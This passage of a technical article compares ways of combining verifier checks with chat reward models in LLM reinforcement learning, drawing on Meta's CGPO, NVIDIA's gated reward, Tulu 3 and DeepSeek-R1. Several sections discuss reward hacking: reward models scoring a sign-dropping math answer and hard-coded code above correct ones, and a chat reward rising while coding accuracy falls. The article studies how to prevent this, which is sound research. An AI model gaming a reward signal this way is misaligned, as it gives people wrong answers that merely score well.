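$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}},$$

which looks like a sum of competing signals. In practice, each prompt earned either the reasoning reward or the general one, plus the language term. This routing is DeepSeek's practice, and the reported scores do not compare it with a run in which the reward model scored everything.

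### A verifier inside the chat-reward run

A developer can also keep the reward model on math and code prompts and overrule it when an answer is wrong. In *The Perfect Blend* (2024), Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task at once: chat, instruction following, math and code, replies that users tend to like, and harmful requests. They started every reinforcement learning run in their main comparison from the same checkpoint, which had already had supervised fine-tuning and a "warm-up" of 3,000 DPO steps.

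On math prompts, a program compared the final answer with the known one. On code prompts, it ran the submitted program against unit tests. The reward for answer $y$ was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. The logistic term estimates the chance that a person would prefer $y$ to the baseline. The team also shrank the reward as an answer's probability rose above the reference model's, and set a looser limit on this drift for math and code than for chat.

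One of their examples shows why the check matters. The problem is to simplify $9 \cdot \frac{12}{7} \cdot \frac{-35}{36}$, which equals −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to an answer that lost the minus sign and 4.59 to the correct one. Without the check, and with the correct answer as the baseline, the wrong answer would earn 0.54 and the correct one 0.50. The check cuts the wrong answer's reward to zero. Their coding example is less convincing. The reward model scored a hard-coded list of cubes above a program that the team labels high quality. But that program uses an integer square root where it needs a cube root, so it wrongly rejects 27.

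One baseline used PPO, without checks, against a single reward model trained on all the preference data. The other was DPO extended to 14,000 steps. Xu and colleagues call their method constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO) and tried it with three training algorithms. The first used ordinary policy gradients. The second fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer that passed the checks. The third was an online form of DPO that paired the highest-scoring passing answer with the lowest-scoring failing one.

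| Benchmark | After warm-up | Longer DPO | PPO, no checks | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, best answer | CGPO, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44% | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| GSM8K | 88% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 49% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
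| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 60% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |

PPO without checks still raised both math scores, as it did in most of Ivison and colleagues' runs. But Meta's reward model was trained partly on preferences between math and code answers, so it was not a pure chat reward model. The policy-gradient version of CGPO scored 2 points higher than PPO on both math benchmarks, which is about two standard errors if the scores are unpaired.

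Without worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model solved about one of HumanEval's 164 problems. With four examples, it solved 66%, so it could still program. Xu and colleagues call the low score severe reward hacking, but it more likely came from a change in how the model presented its code that left the scoring program unable to use it. The warm-up model already had a milder version of the problem, solving 15% without examples and 70% with them.

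The checks also trained the model to present its code in a form that Meta's code verifier can read. The verifier extracts the program from a code block and fails even a correct solution if it cannot extract it. Better formatting probably explains most of the rise from 15% to 76%, since the score with four examples rose only from 70% to 71%. CGPO's lead over PPO with four examples is eight HumanEval problems, or about one standard error.

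PPO and CGPO differ in their reward models, drift limits and checks, so the table alone cannot isolate the effect of the checks. Xu and colleagues reran the policy-gradient version of CGPO without any checks and changed nothing else. Scores on code tests without worked examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, as they had with PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-example code tests still rose, but by much less than with the checks. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of verifiers in chat-reward training, but it also removed the checks for factual errors and needless refusals, which might explain some of the difference.

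Later work on math reasoning used the method, including *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) and *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025). In *Think Smarter not Harder*, an answer counts only if it is correct and its log-probability has not risen too far above the reference model's.

### Adding the two rewards together

NVIDIA used a similar rule to train its thinking-only models to follow instructions. Early runs that rewarded only the verifier's verdict had lowered chat quality, because a badly written summary could earn full marks for staying under 300 words. Wang and colleagues therefore let the reward model rank the answers that passed:

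$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat R_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the reward model's score, normalized within the group as in GRPO.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries, A to D, and the reward model scores them 6, 4, 2 and 0. A and D are too long. The mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The logistic function turns these into 0.79, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.21. NVIDIA's rule gives rewards of 0, 1.61, 1.39 and 0.

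GRPO then normalizes these rewards again. The last four columns of the table show the result for four ways of combining the same verdicts and scores.

| Summary | Passes | Score | Raw values added | Each normalized, then added | Score squeezed to 0–1, then added | NVIDIA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 6 | 1.09 | 0.24 | −0.38 | −0.99 |
| B | yes | 4 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
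| C | yes | 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| D | no | 0 | −1.53 | −1.66 | −1.45 | −0.99 |

Adding the raw values reinforces A most, even though A breaks the instruction, because the reward model's scores vary much more than the verifier's. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, addresses this difference in scale with a method called GDPO, which normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, with equal weights, that reduces the push toward A but doesn't reverse it. If the reward model's score is instead squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 before it is added, every passing summary gets a higher total than every failing one.

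NVIDIA's rule goes further than the other three by ignoring the reward model's scores for failing answers. The difference is largest when the whole group fails, because every reward is then zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the other three rules, the policy would learn to write the kind of failing answer that the reward model scores highest, which on a hard math problem means a wrong solution. When the whole group passes, NVIDIA's rule amounts to ordinary reward-model training.

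Meta's rule uses the same gate but leaves out the bonus of 1. A correct answer with a low reward model score can therefore receive a reward close to zero, almost the same as a wrong answer. On math prompts, this weakens the incentive to be right when the reward model gives correct solutions low scores.

Chat scores fell by 3 to 4 points during the stage that used the combined reward, though Wang and colleagues describe this reward as achieving the best of both worlds. They compare it only with their early verifier-only runs, for which they give no scores. They did not use it in the math or code stages, where the reward depended only on correctness and a penalty for mixing languages.

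### Reward-model scores on top of a math verifier

*Tulu 3* describes PPO runs that started from a DPO checkpoint and trained on the GSM8K math training questions. In one set of runs, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none. In the other, the team added a general reward model's scores to those points. They repeated the comparison with six KL coefficients from 0.1 to 0.001.

The verifier alone gave better GSM8K results than the verifier combined with the reward model's (RM's) scores. Adding the scores also seemed to make the results noisier, especially the average over all the project's benchmarks. The team advises against it: "Do Not Use the Scores from RM." The results are plotted as accuracy against KL divergence, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

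The 10-point reward would usually keep correct answers ahead of wrong ones, so the harm may come from questions that the policy always or never solves. On those questions, the verifier gives every answer the same score, so the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. A gate like NVIDIA's would remove the reward model's influence on questions the policy never solves. *Tulu 3* tested only the plain sum of the two rewards, so its advice may not apply to gated rewards.

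PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The same project also used a general reward model as the starting point for the value model, which does not involve its reward scores. This gave the highest GSM8K accuracy, and higher average scores than starting from the DPO model.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a smaller addition to the reward. To stop the model from mixing languages, the team rewarded each answer by the share of its reasoning written in the target language, regardless of whether the answer was correct. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding this reward left math accuracy about the same and slightly lowered coding accuracy. The team kept it because the answers were easier to read.

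### Chat reward first or last

Developers place preference training at almost every point in the sequence.

| Model | Order of training after supervised fine-tuning | What supports the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | DPO, then verifiable rewards | runs from the SFT and DPO checkpoints |
| Meta's CGPO models | short DPO, then all tasks together | runs from three starting points |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF, instruction following, math, code, software engineering | early runs in other orders, described without scores |
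| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | instruction following, mixed tasks, RLHF | the team's experience with chat scores |
| DeepSeek-R1 | verifiable rewards, more fine-tuning, then mixed rewards | scores after each stage |
| Qwen3 | verifiable rewards, mode fusion, then mixed rewards | scores after each stage |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, lists the larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following DeepSeek's recipe, which ends by training the policy against a general reward model. This shows that developers have widely copied the order, but it isn't evidence that the order protects math accuracy.

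NVIDIA's team tried other training orders. Running math training directly after RLHF gave very similar results to running it after instruction-following training. Putting instruction-following training before RLHF gave much worse results in the two-mode model, but the team does not say whether math, chat or both got worse.

DeepSeek and Alibaba mix domains in training, while Wang and colleagues train on one at a time and give several reasons for doing so. Checking a math answer is much faster than running a program, so a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check. Separate stages also let Wang's team choose the length limit and other settings for each domain. These advantages are mainly practical, and the team did not publish a joint run on the same model and data. Meta gets some of the same flexibility in a single run by giving each task its own reward model, checks and drift limit, and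 adding up the tasks' gradients at every step.

Comparing the finished models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and NVIDIA would not show which order is best. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the data, the value estimates and the sampling method. The three companies differ in all or most of these.

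*Tulu 3* includes a small controlled test of whether preference training should come before training on verifiable rewards. Policies started from the SFT and DPO checkpoints reached the same training reward on GSM8K, but the SFT one moved further from its starting point at the same KL coefficient. The stronger starting model usually scored better on the test set. This agrees with the Olmo 3 result, where DPO before the reasoning stage did not lastingly reduce math accuracy.

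### How much preference training is too much

A test at Meta suggests that a little preference training before reinforcement learning helps, but that a lot can hurt. Xu and colleagues ran the policy-gradient version of CGPO from the SFT model, from the warm-up model with 3,000 steps of DPO, and from the baseline with 14,000 steps. The warm-up model was a better starting point than the SFT model on everything except GSM8K.

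The model with the most DPO began with the highest scores but never finished above the other two. Its scores on MATH, on code with four examples and on helpfulness dropped markedly late in training. The team suggests that long DPO training narrows the range of answers a policy will try, which gives reinforcement learning fewer answers to learn from. Other researchers have measured a similar loss of variety after RLHF. Each starting point had only one run. The DPO data also included math and code preferences, so pure chat preferences might have a different limit.

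DeepSeek used general prompts with preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it plots the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls.

That plot clearly shows a chat reward and coding accuracy moving in opposite directions within one model. DeepSeek had taken some care over the reward model, matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers and averaging four judgments per pair. But the plot covers only one benchmark, and it does not show how accuracy would have changed without the preference reward.

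The published scores also don't show whether the 400 steps with preference rewards lowered math and coding accuracy. Over the whole last stage, AIME 2024 rose from 78.1% to 79.8% and the model's Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029, while its AlpacaEval 2 score went from 62.1% to 87.6%. Gains from the first 1,300 steps, which used no preference rewards, could have hidden a small loss in the last 400. Accuracy could equally have kept rising in those steps, since the checked rewards continued alongside the preference rewards.

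A limit of 400 steps would not apply directly to another developer's training. DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning stage used 512 answers per step. If the last stage did too, 400 steps would be about 205,000 answers, only some of them to general prompts. NVIDIA's RLHF stage used about 800 steps of 1,024 answers each, or roughly 819,000 answers, and math and code scores rose. NVIDIA trained smaller models, excluded math and code prompts, and ran its math and code stages afterwards. Any of these differences could explain why scores rose despite the larger number of answers. NVIDIA's 2026 model used about 30 steps.

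A developer can test math and code accuracy during training instead of guessing how many steps to run. The Tulu 3 team tested its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps during the verifiable-reward stage and kept the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval. The same method would work during a chat-reward stage, where DeepSeek's plot suggests that a drop in accuracy doesn't show up in the reward. The developer would need different problems for the final score.
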